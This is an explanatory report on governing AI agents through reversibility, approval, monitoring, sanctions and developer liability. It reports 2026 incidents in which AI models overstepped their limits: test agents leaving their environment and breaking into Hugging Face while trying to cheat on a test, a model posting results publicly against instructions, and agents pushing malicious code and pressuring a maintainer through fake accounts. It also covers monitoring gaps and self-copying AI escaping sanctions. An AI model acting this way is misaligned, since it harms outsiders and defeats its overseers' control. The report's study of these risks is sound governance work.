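This works only if the agent cannot delete the backups too. The company must also keep the backups for longer than it takes to notice the mistake. If it keeps them for 30 days and notices on day 45, the files are gone. Whatever staff wrote after the last backup is lost in any case.

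Payments are different. Suppose once a year a forged invoice leads an agent to pay $20,000 to a criminal, who immediately moves the money out of reach. The company loses $20,000 whether it notices after 15 minutes or that evening. A person who approved payments in advance and recognised 90% of forgeries would reduce the expected annual loss to $2,000, saving $18,000.

Requiring approval for every payment might still be wasteful. If the agent makes 100 payments a day and a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends two minutes checking each one, approval costs about $41,700 over 250 working days. If only four payments a day exceed $5,000, checking just those costs about $1,700 over the same period and catches the forgery equally often.

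A message can be just as hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal Slack, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This leak helped other people's research, but if the message had contained a patient's medical history, closing it quickly would not have restored the patient's privacy.

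### How to make actions reversible

Companies can often change how an agent works so that fewer of its actions are final. They can back up files, and they can have the agent edit a copy of a program or document, with a person reviewing the finished copy before it replaces the original. That one review can take the place of hundreds of approvals. Companies can also try a change on a few customers first. If a fault would cost each of 100,000 customers $10, trying the change on 1% of them limits the loss to $10,000 instead of $1 million.

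A spending cap limits the loss while nobody is watching, though it does not recover money already spent. If an agent can spend at most $200 a day and somebody reads its records once a week, it can waste no more than $1,400 before the review. The cap has to apply to total spending, because a limit on each payment would still allow any number of small ones.

Delayed execution holds an action for a set time, during which anyone responsible can cancel it. Unlike with approval, the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. The hold has to be longer than the time needed to detect and stop a mistake. If an accountant reads the list of payments every morning, a 24-hour hold is enough on most days, but a payment made on Friday needs a longer one. A hold has option value because new information may arrive while the action can still be cancelled. But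 delay makes some actions less useful, such as replying to a stranded traveller.

These measures are themselves upfront restrictions, but they are much narrower than requiring approval for every action. The agent can still do nearly all its work, and people can wait until afterwards to review it. However, these measures cannot make a stolen secret private again, and a company cannot ensure that actions in other people's systems can be undone.

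### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to attempts to cheat on the test by finding its solutions elsewhere. OpenAI had built the most active model only for internal research.

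Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first known action to 9 July and the entry of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, eight days after the models had entered Hugging Face's main systems and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The alert was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

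In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They dealt with the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. In the relation above, a warning shortens the response only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent.

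The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports evidence from OpenAI's investigation that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. Training can reward cheating that nobody notices, so harm may become more frequent while people are still trying to detect it.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may overstate how well the system would catch future incidents, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

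Log review came too late to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face but helped with the repair. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the sequence of events from about 17,600 log entries. It then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. But the agents had obtained a limited amount of private data, and some had copied private test material into a public dataset. The repair could not undo those disclosures.

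Logs may also be incomplete. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) examined other reported activity by OpenAI agents, directed at the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so they could not rule out, from public information alone, that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Like the Danish wage reports, a log is good evidence only if those it describes cannot change it.

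After the July incident, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It made it compulsory to monitor written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. The company also paused an important kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, so its weak controls delayed its work as well as damaging its reputation.

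The September incident was an early test of these changes. Detection took 12 minutes, compared with more than a week in July, but the automatic stop failed. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

### Agents that acted against real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

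AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to learn what they can do. These agents therefore did not have to escape to get online, and AISI had not told them what they must not do there.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI had not set up its monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Staff began to investigate within an hour of noticing the transfers, according to the news site Cyber Daily, and Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that they declared an incident and ended the tests. This quick response could not make up for the three days in which the activity went undetected. OpenAI had the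 opposite problem in September, when it was slow to stop an incident it had noticed quickly.

The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. That was partly luck, because keeping the malicious code out of the project depended on a stranger who had not agreed to take part.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers now have to justify internet access, which is no longer granted by default. AISI also added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. By 1 October, about two months after the incident, it could resume most of its testing.

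In a later analysis, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned that detection after an incident will not be enough on its own. Their position seems right for tests like these, because the people at risk were outsiders who could not consent or prepare, and AISI had no way to reverse what an agent did to them.

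### Isolation, monitoring and blocking at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's controls change as a model moves from research to the public. It lists containment for research, close monitoring for employee use, and protection "at scale" for public use. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. It trains models without live internet access, puts barriers around the networks they use, and has teams of its own models try to get out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses monitoring that automatically stops a research model's work and alerts security staff if the model gets online. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

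Employees need the internet and the company's systems to do their jobs, so isolating the model would make it useless to them. Before they get access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Once they have access, the company depends much more on monitoring and on its ability to intervene.

For public release, OpenAI tests the model again, examines the alerts from employees' use, and has outside parties test its protections against misuse. Its public products also have controls that the July tests lacked, including classifiers and automatic review of an agent's actions. These controls can block some conduct before it does harm.

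OpenAI therefore places the strictest upfront restrictions on the models it knows least about, and relaxes them as it gathers evidence. This resembles the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. But a model with real access may still do something it never did in a test. Employees had already begun to use the model that posted its results publicly when OpenAI learned of several of its failures, and OpenAI had to withdraw access while it built better safeguards.

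### The case against approving everything

The agents in the Hugging Face incident took about 17,600 actions in less than five days. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would have needed about 147 hours, more than the 120 hours in five days. Useful agents may work at a similar pace. If a busy programmer takes 10 minutes to answer each approval request, an agent that makes 600 requests will spend 100 hours waiting during a task that would otherwise take two hours.

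Requiring approval for more actions can also mean that reviewers catch fewer mistakes, because tired reviewers stop reading. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that someone facing a mass of information under time pressure provides real oversight, and they warn that approval can become a rubber stamp.

Suppose one of an agent's 600 daily actions would do irreversible harm. A reviewer who gives each action 20 seconds might recognise it 30% of the time. Suppose instead that software selects the 12 riskiest actions and the reviewer spends two minutes on each. If the harmful action is among the 12 in 95% of cases and the reviewer recognises it 90% of the time, the chance of catching it rises to about 86%. The work takes 24 minutes instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Selective approval would be less likely to catch the harmful action only if the software selected it less than a third of the time.

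Much of what agents do is also easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse an agent's edit. A draft, a search or a calculation usually affects nobody until a person uses it. Requiring approval slows such work and prevents hardly any lasting harm.

It is hard to identify the exceptions beforehand, especially when the harm comes from a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI now has a monitor that follows a long task from start to finish. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue. The user has to decide only when something looks wrong, and can dismiss a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the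 unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor.

The two July incidents may also make ordinary agents look more dangerous than they are, since both happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that, on the test involved in its incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. A business whose agent edits documents does not need the same controls as a laboratory testing whether an agent can break into computers. But public products handle far more tasks than tests do. If a product handled a thousand times as many tasks of the same kind, a hundredfold lower rate would still produce ten times as many attacks.

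## Can an AI agent be deterred by sanctions?

Approval, blocking and monitoring limit what an AI agent can do, whatever it is inclined to do. A sanction that takes the agent out of service can do the same. But a sanction deters an agent only if the agent anticipates it and chooses differently as a result.

Sanctions can deter an AI agent only if it foresees the penalty, prefers to avoid it, and still considers it at the next opportunity to break the rules. Many agents start each task with no memory of the last, so a fine for one task does not affect the next unless someone records it in the agent's instructions or memory, or the developer designs the agent to take fines into account.

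According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. An agent designed to value its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one designed to value its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

Other sanctions do not depend on what the agent values. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists several, including removing an agent from a register, barring it from certain activities, modifying it and destroying it. These would incapacitate an agent that did not fear them, but they come too late to prevent its first offence.

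### An agent that counts penalties as costs

Becker's model of an offender who compares gains with expected penalties describes most people poorly, but Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that it could describe a machine accurately. Their *machina economica* predicts the results of each possible action, scores them on a single scale and takes the action with the highest expected score. If legal sanctions count in that score, the law can deter the machine even though it has no conscience and nobody could sensibly blame it.

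In one example, a trading agent's only goal is profit. It discovers spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Honest trading is worth 2 units to the agent. Spoofing is worth 10, or 8 if the authorities detect it, because detection damages the trader's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, spoofing has an expected value of 9.6, so the agent spoofs. Adding a sanction of 100 if it is detected lowers that value to −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

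By the same arithmetic, any sanction above 38 would deter the agent at 20% detection, and a sanction of 100 would deter it as long as it expected detection at least 8% of the time. Becker's idea of offsetting rare detection with enormous penalties fails with people partly because they run out of money. It might work better with AI agents, since the penalty is a number in a calculation and nobody has to be able to pay it. Nerantzi and Sartor still advise against extreme penalties, because the authorities may accuse the wrong agent and because an agent should sometimes break a rule to avoid something much worse.

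They also consider a machine that rules out illegal actions entirely. They see some advantage in one that weighs the consequences of breaking the law instead, because it can handle cases where the law would rather have someone pay damages than keep a contract no matter what. A hybrid could rule out the gravest crimes, such as homicide, and weigh heavily against lesser ones.

In all these designs, somebody has to build the penalty into the machine. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey as saying that sanctions will deter robots only if their algorithms take sanctions into account. Nerantzi and Sartor accept this, and would require whoever deploys an agent to install a suitable mechanism. Their proposal is therefore closer to an upfront restriction than it first appears, because safety would depend on what the deployer did before the agent started trading, and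 nobody would have to punish the agent if the mechanism worked.

Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that such machines are still rare. Most of today's agents run on language models, which have no explicit score from which a programmer could subtract 100. Only experiments can show whether these agents behave as if they had one.

### The case for punishing people instead

In 2015 Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper. Its creators had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and an art gallery exhibited the program's purchases, including Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything except the Ecstasy.

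*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) asks whether the law should ever punish an AI. It focuses on harm that would be a crime if a person did it, but for which no identifiable person is criminally to blame. It finds that a coherent legal case for punishment is possible, because courts already convict corporations, which are not people either. Punishment might deter future harm and would publicly condemn the harm already done.

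Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that the drawbacks of punishing AI would outweigh the benefits. It would require radical changes to the law, confuse the idea of guilt, and could harm innocent people connected with the machine. It might also encourage claims that machines have rights. They would instead make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people and perhaps expand civil liability, which they expect to bring much the same benefits.

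Their article appeared five years before Nerantzi and Sartor's, so they were not responding to the idea of a machine designed to take sanctions into account. The two positions are also partly compatible, since Nerantzi and Sartor want a separate system for machines and would leave the criminal law for humans as it is. The two sides disagree about whether penalizing the machine adds anything to penalizing people. Penalizing the Darknet Shopper would probably have added little. Its creators could have started another copy the next day, whereas the prospect of being fined themselves would have given them a reason to restrict it to lawful shops.

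### Blocking and punishing in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared blocking crimes with punishing them in a simulated town. They published their hypotheses and methods before each of four studies, which had 79 runs in total. The town's ten agents all ran on the same Grok model, but each had its own personality profile. They took one turn per simulated hour and could talk, work, vote and move around. They could also commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case because a town of Grok agents had turned violent and died out within four days in an earlier simulation by the company Emergence AI.

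In the blocking runs, software refused every attempted crime before it took effect. It refused 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crime occurred.

In the deterrence runs, agents could commit crimes, but victims and witnesses could report them, and the offender was penalized as soon as a report was proven. One version relied on witnesses and set the chance of proof at the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action, such as 30% for a punch. In the other version, every action left a digitally signed record, so a report of a real crime was always proven.

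The table shows the second and third studies, with five runs for each row. One agent, called Anchor, appears separately.

| Rule | Simulated days | All crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study: no enforcement | 15 | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Second study: sanctions, witnesses | 15 | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Second study: sanctions, signed records | 15 | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Second study: blocking | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
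| Third study: sanctions, witnesses | 10 | 154 | 126 | 28 |
| Third study: sanctions, signed records | 10 | 118 | 107 | 11 |

In the second study, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and they reported only 16% of crimes in the witness version and 4% in the version with signed records. The third study let them report from anywhere, and the share rose to about a third in both versions. In that study, signed records proved 92% of reports, against 42% with witnesses. The runs with signed records also had fewer offences, 118 against 154 overall, and fewer in four of the five matched pairs of runs.

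In the third study, punishment had no visible effect on Anchor, the agent that committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

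### Was it a fair test of deterrence?

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence could not replace prevention in their town. The results support that conclusion for the rules they used, but under those rules offenders could expect to gain from crime, so the rational offender in Becker's model would also have kept offending. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that determined an agent's pay. A proven report took away 210 points, but victims and witnesses reported only about 33% of crimes. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points if proof was certain, and about 34 if it relied on witnesses.

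With signed records, a modest change would have made agents lose points from crime on average: reporting 39% of offences instead of 33%, or raising the penalty from 210 points to 250. With witnesses, the penalty would have had to be about 500 points. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test a penalty large enough to make crime a net loss, so the study cannot show how agents would respond to one.

A larger fine might not have changed Anchor's behavior, since taking away the reward made no clear difference. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence from the second study, crime fell in three of six matched pairs of runs and rose in the other three. Anchor seems to have committed crimes mainly because its profile called for conflict. If so, these penalties could not have deterred it.

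The other nine agents may have responded to enforcement. In the second study, they committed 39 crimes without it, and 18 and 9 in the two cases with it. But in the third study's witness version, they committed 2.8 crimes a day in total, slightly more than the 2.6 a day without enforcement in the second study. Agents in the runs with signed records were also told that a reported crime was always proven, so this announcement may have mattered as much as the proof itself.

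The penalties left Anchor free to act. A court would eventually have jailed a person with such a record, and a company can suspend an agent much more easily than a state can jail someone. The study therefore compares blocking with fines, and does not show what fines combined with suspension would have achieved.

Blocking was also unusually easy in this town, because the software removed only four of the agents' 39 tools and nobody needed those four for honest work. *C* in the earlier test was therefore close to zero, and even a small reduction in harm would have justified the restriction. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents might lose under broader rules. They also found that blocking has to be complete. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

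The evidence comes from three to five runs per condition on one model, and the results varied so much that the researchers did not calculate statistical significance. They also have an interest in the result, because two of them designed the record-keeping protocol used in the study and all three designed the system of rules that did the blocking. They published the plans, the code and every run, which reduces this problem, but no independent researchers have repeated the study yet.

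### Agents that responded to penalties

Sanctions worked much better in a simulated market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much to produce of two goods. Such firms often divide the market without any agreement, each dominating one good so that both earn more. The study ran the simulation 90 times under each of three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and the ban enforced with penalties.

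Under the enforced ban, a simple program checked the public market data every round. Suspicious patterns led first to a warning, then to fines that rose from 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort to suspension from the market. Firms could also earn credits for returning to competition. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the enforced ban. The difference between no rules and the written ban was too small to be reliable.

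The improvement appeared in all six combinations of models, including one in which both firms ran on a version of Grok, so the contrast with the simulated town probably has more to do with the task than with the model's developer. The firms were pursuing profit, and the fine came directly out of it. A notice in every round told them their status, so they did not need to remember it, and detection did not depend on victims coming forward.

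But the threat alone was rarely enough. Enforcement began in 81 of the 90 runs, and the program imposed 427 fines. The notices also told firms how to recover their good standing, and that guidance may explain part of the effect. The program also checked for the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while cooperating in some other way, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

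Another experiment suggests that a weak sanction can be worse than none. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, against $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again obeyed every time.

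Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the small fine could not have outweighed the saving even if an audit had been certain. The large fine outweighed it if the chance of an audit was more than one in three. Gemini's choices when there was a fine fit this calculation, but the calculation does not explain why it always obeyed when there was none. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they saw it as a price. Five of the twelve models ignored the small fine and always obeyed the direct command.

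When the regulation was worded less firmly and enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but telling it that another company had been fined raised this to 92%. A sentence in the instructions can therefore serve some of the function that memory serves in people. But an urgent deadline could undo this effect. With weak enforcement and no special instruction to obey the law, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when an employee said the purchase was urgent.

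These were single decisions about penalties described in text, and no agent incurred one. They show that a threat can influence some models' decisions, but not that punishment changes an agent's later behavior.

Agents may also avoid enforcement when they can choose where to operate. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join either a group that punished members for failing to contribute or a group without punishment. Models trained to reason at length tended to choose the group without punishment and exploit it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Sanctions on agents would therefore have to apply wherever the agents operate.

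The town and the market also differ in whether an upfront restriction could have worked. Software can block every punch, because nobody needs to throw one. A decision to produce 80 units is ordinary business and becomes harmful only as part of a pattern, so software cannot block it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues themselves recommend deterrence for actions that cannot be blocked in advance, and the market experiment suggests that deterrence can work for such actions.

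### Retraining as a sanction

A developer can respond to misconduct by changing the agent itself, which a court cannot do to a human offender. In one common form of training, the developer scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A low score for cheating resembles a punishment, but the adjustment changes what the model tends to do whether or not the model fears or remembers it. The change applies to every copy that the company runs.

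Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic assessment that replayed the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a public software project during AISI's tests. The model from the incident began the attack in 83% of replays, and newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%. The newer models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising misconduct, but the difference is much larger than any change a fine produced in Anchor.

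Retraining still depends on detection. Suppose a model gains 10 points for cheating unnoticed, loses 10 if the developer notices, and gets nothing for honest work. If the developer notices 30% of cheating, cheating earns 4 points on average, so training makes it more common. The penalty would have to exceed about 23 points to reverse this, by the same logic as the *h*/*p* rule for fines. Penalising visible misconduct can also make it less visible instead of less common, as *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes from experiments on models' written reasoning.

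Retraining works better as incapacitation or reform than as deterrence. It also requires control of the weights, so it cannot be used on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

An AI that had escaped human control would be even harder to sanction. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that if such an AI could copy itself and obtain its own computing power, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might no longer work.

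The threat of deletion is weaker against an AI that can copy itself. If the authorities had a 90% chance of finding and deleting each copy, and the chances were independent, the AI would have a 65% chance of keeping at least one copy out of ten, and over a 99% chance with 50 copies. Shutdown is also a weak deterrent for an AI that expects to be shut down anyway.

An escaped AI might still have something to lose, such as electricity or the cooperation of people who sell it services. But a threat to cut these off deters only if somebody can carry it out, and an AI that foresaw the threat could look for other suppliers. Generous and colleagues allow that such an escape may be unlikely in the near term. Still, sanctions cannot replace the measures that keep an AI from escaping.

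### Finding the person behind the agent

Most agents work for somebody who can be fined. Anchor did not choose its profile, and penalizing whoever wrote it could have worked even though 54 penalties on Anchor did not. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI Crime* project similarly proposes that only people who fail to give their agents a legal compliance mechanism, or who delegate to them carelessly, should be liable to punishment. Such a punishment would be an act-based sanction if it applied before the agent had done any harm.

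Some harm would still be nobody's fault, because even a careful operator's agent can do something nobody foresaw. Nerantzi and Sartor suggest that the agent's users might then have to pay compensation simply because they chose to use it.

Authorities can impose either kind of sanction only if they can connect an agent with its operator. Suppose an operator can make $50,000 by letting an agent manipulate a market. Investigators notice 60% of such schemes but can trace only 20% of the agents behind them to their operators. The chance of punishment is 12%, so the fine has to exceed about $417,000 to deter the operator. If agents carry a reliable identifier and investigators can trace 90% of them, the chance rises to 54% and a fine of about $93,000 is enough.

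An identifier is useful only if it leads to a person or company. If it identifies only the agent, an operator can abandon a punished agent and start a new one, as banned users do with accounts. Digital signatures can show which key was used to authorise an action, which makes it difficult for the key's owner to deny responsibility later. But stolen keys would mislead investigators too.

Deterrence also depends on who keeps the records. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When they programmed that organisation to cheat, its own agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, but upheld all 55 false accusations it made against other organisations' agents. Innocent agents faced more punishment than guilty ones, so sanctions could not have deterred anyone. When every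 organisation checked the signed records for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers expected these results because of how they built the two systems, so the study illustrates the danger of a dishonest record-keeper but does not measure how common one would be.

A requirement to identify agents is an upfront restriction, though a lighter one than requiring approval for what they do. Honest operators would lose some privacy, and dishonest ones would try to run agents without identifiers. Banks, marketplaces and cloud companies could make that less profitable by refusing to deal with such agents. An agent that only needs to send an email or read a public website would be much harder to exclude.

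## Can liability and penalties replace advance approval for AI developers?

The companies that train the most powerful models are easier to find and sanction than anonymous hackers, foreign spies or escaped AI agents. If sanctions can replace upfront restrictions anywhere in AI governance, they should be able to do so for these companies.

Under advance approval, a government agency would examine each powerful model and decide whether the company may release it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with new medicines. Liability could largely replace this approval for harms that victims can trace and a large company can pay for. It works less well for disasters that would cost more than the company owns, and most proposed fixes for this problem bring back some advance control.

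### The case for making developers pay

The developer of a powerful model collects the profits, while much of the risk falls on people who never bought anything from it. Economists call this an external cost and usually recommend charging it to whoever causes it. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton adds about the same amount to global warming, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that AI developers should instead pay damages after harm occurs. Weil reasons that a tax would be guesswork because nobody can say how much risk one company's decision adds, whereas victims will often be able to trace an injury to a particular system and its maker.

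An approval system requires officials to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival or poses little danger. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that this disagreement is a reason to prefer liability, because lawmakers do not have to settle it first. Under liability, a company will pay little unless it is wrong about its model's safety, in which case it may pay a lot.

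Weil favours strict liability because courts usually ask a narrow question in negligence cases. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company used the standard safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system when so little is known about making it safe. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for all the harm it does, so it must consider that second question too. It also has a reason to invent new safety measures, whereas a regulator can usually require only the known ones.

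In some cases nobody seems to be at fault. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims might not be able to name a precaution the developer should have taken. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would not require them to. It would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would have been a civil wrong had a human done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

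### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

A big enough catastrophe would leave even a large developer unable to pay all the damages it owed. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of much greater harm.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its human supervisors and a monitoring AI system. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also concludes that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each harmed participant receives another $20 million, and the company pays $2.01 billion in total.

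OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which came close to being a real case. If Hugging Face sued, ordinary damages would cover losses such as the cost of rebuilding the affected machines, while Weil's punitive damages would depend on what else such models might have done.

US courts would probably resist awarding such large punitive damages. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that the Constitution rarely allows a multiple above nine. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and notes that some precedents allow high multiples.

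The jury would also have to estimate the risk. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would fall to $200 million, and at 2% it would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that a regulator needs such an estimate too, and has to make it before seeing how the system fails. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it weakens the claim that liability avoids the disagreement about risk, because experts would still disagree later, in front of a jury.

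A near miss may also never happen. By the *h*/*p* rule, a $2 billion award matches the danger only if using such a system is certain to lead to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If the chance is one in ten, the award must be $20 billion, and if it is one in a thousand, $2 trillion. Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if such warnings are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no warning.

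### What victims would have to prove

Even under strict liability, victims have to show that the developer's system caused their injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's. Other companies may have modified the model or sold access to it. Courts may also decide that the thief alone is responsible if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies' public warnings make misuse easier to foresee, but American states disagree about whether gun makers should pay for shootings, and they may also disagree about AI developers.

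Lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that don't clarify the law for other companies. Weil accepts that judges may move too slowly and wants legislatures to set liability rules in advance. Companies would then know what they could have to pay, and that expectation changes their behaviour.

Even clear rules let each company decide whether to release a model, and a company may be too optimistic about the risk. Suppose five developers could each earn $1 billion by releasing a similar model, and the true expected liability is $2 billion. Their estimates of that liability are $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion, $2 billion, $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion, which are correct on average. The first developer releases its model, exposing the public to a danger that the other four judged too great. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a strong reason to require certain precautions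 of every developer, whatever it believes about its own model.

Some harms fall outside liability. A voter misled by AI propaganda has no injury that a court can easily value. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush and release something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm, even if its decision set off the events that led to it.

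Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and liability, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. Courts can judge precautions that no regulator has thought of, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in 50 states than to influence a single agency.

### How much could Anthropic pay?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings make it possible to test a leading developer's ability to pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

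The total is about $228 billion, before subtracting what the company has spent since September. Anthropic could easily pay the $2.01 billion in Weil's example, which is about 12% of its revenue for the quarter. It might also be able to pay for a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*).

However, Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. If a huge judgment bankrupted the company, its suppliers would claim a share of what was left. Suppose it had $150 billion left and owed $300 billion each to its victims and its suppliers. If all ranked equally, the victims would receive $75 billion, a quarter of what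 they were owed.

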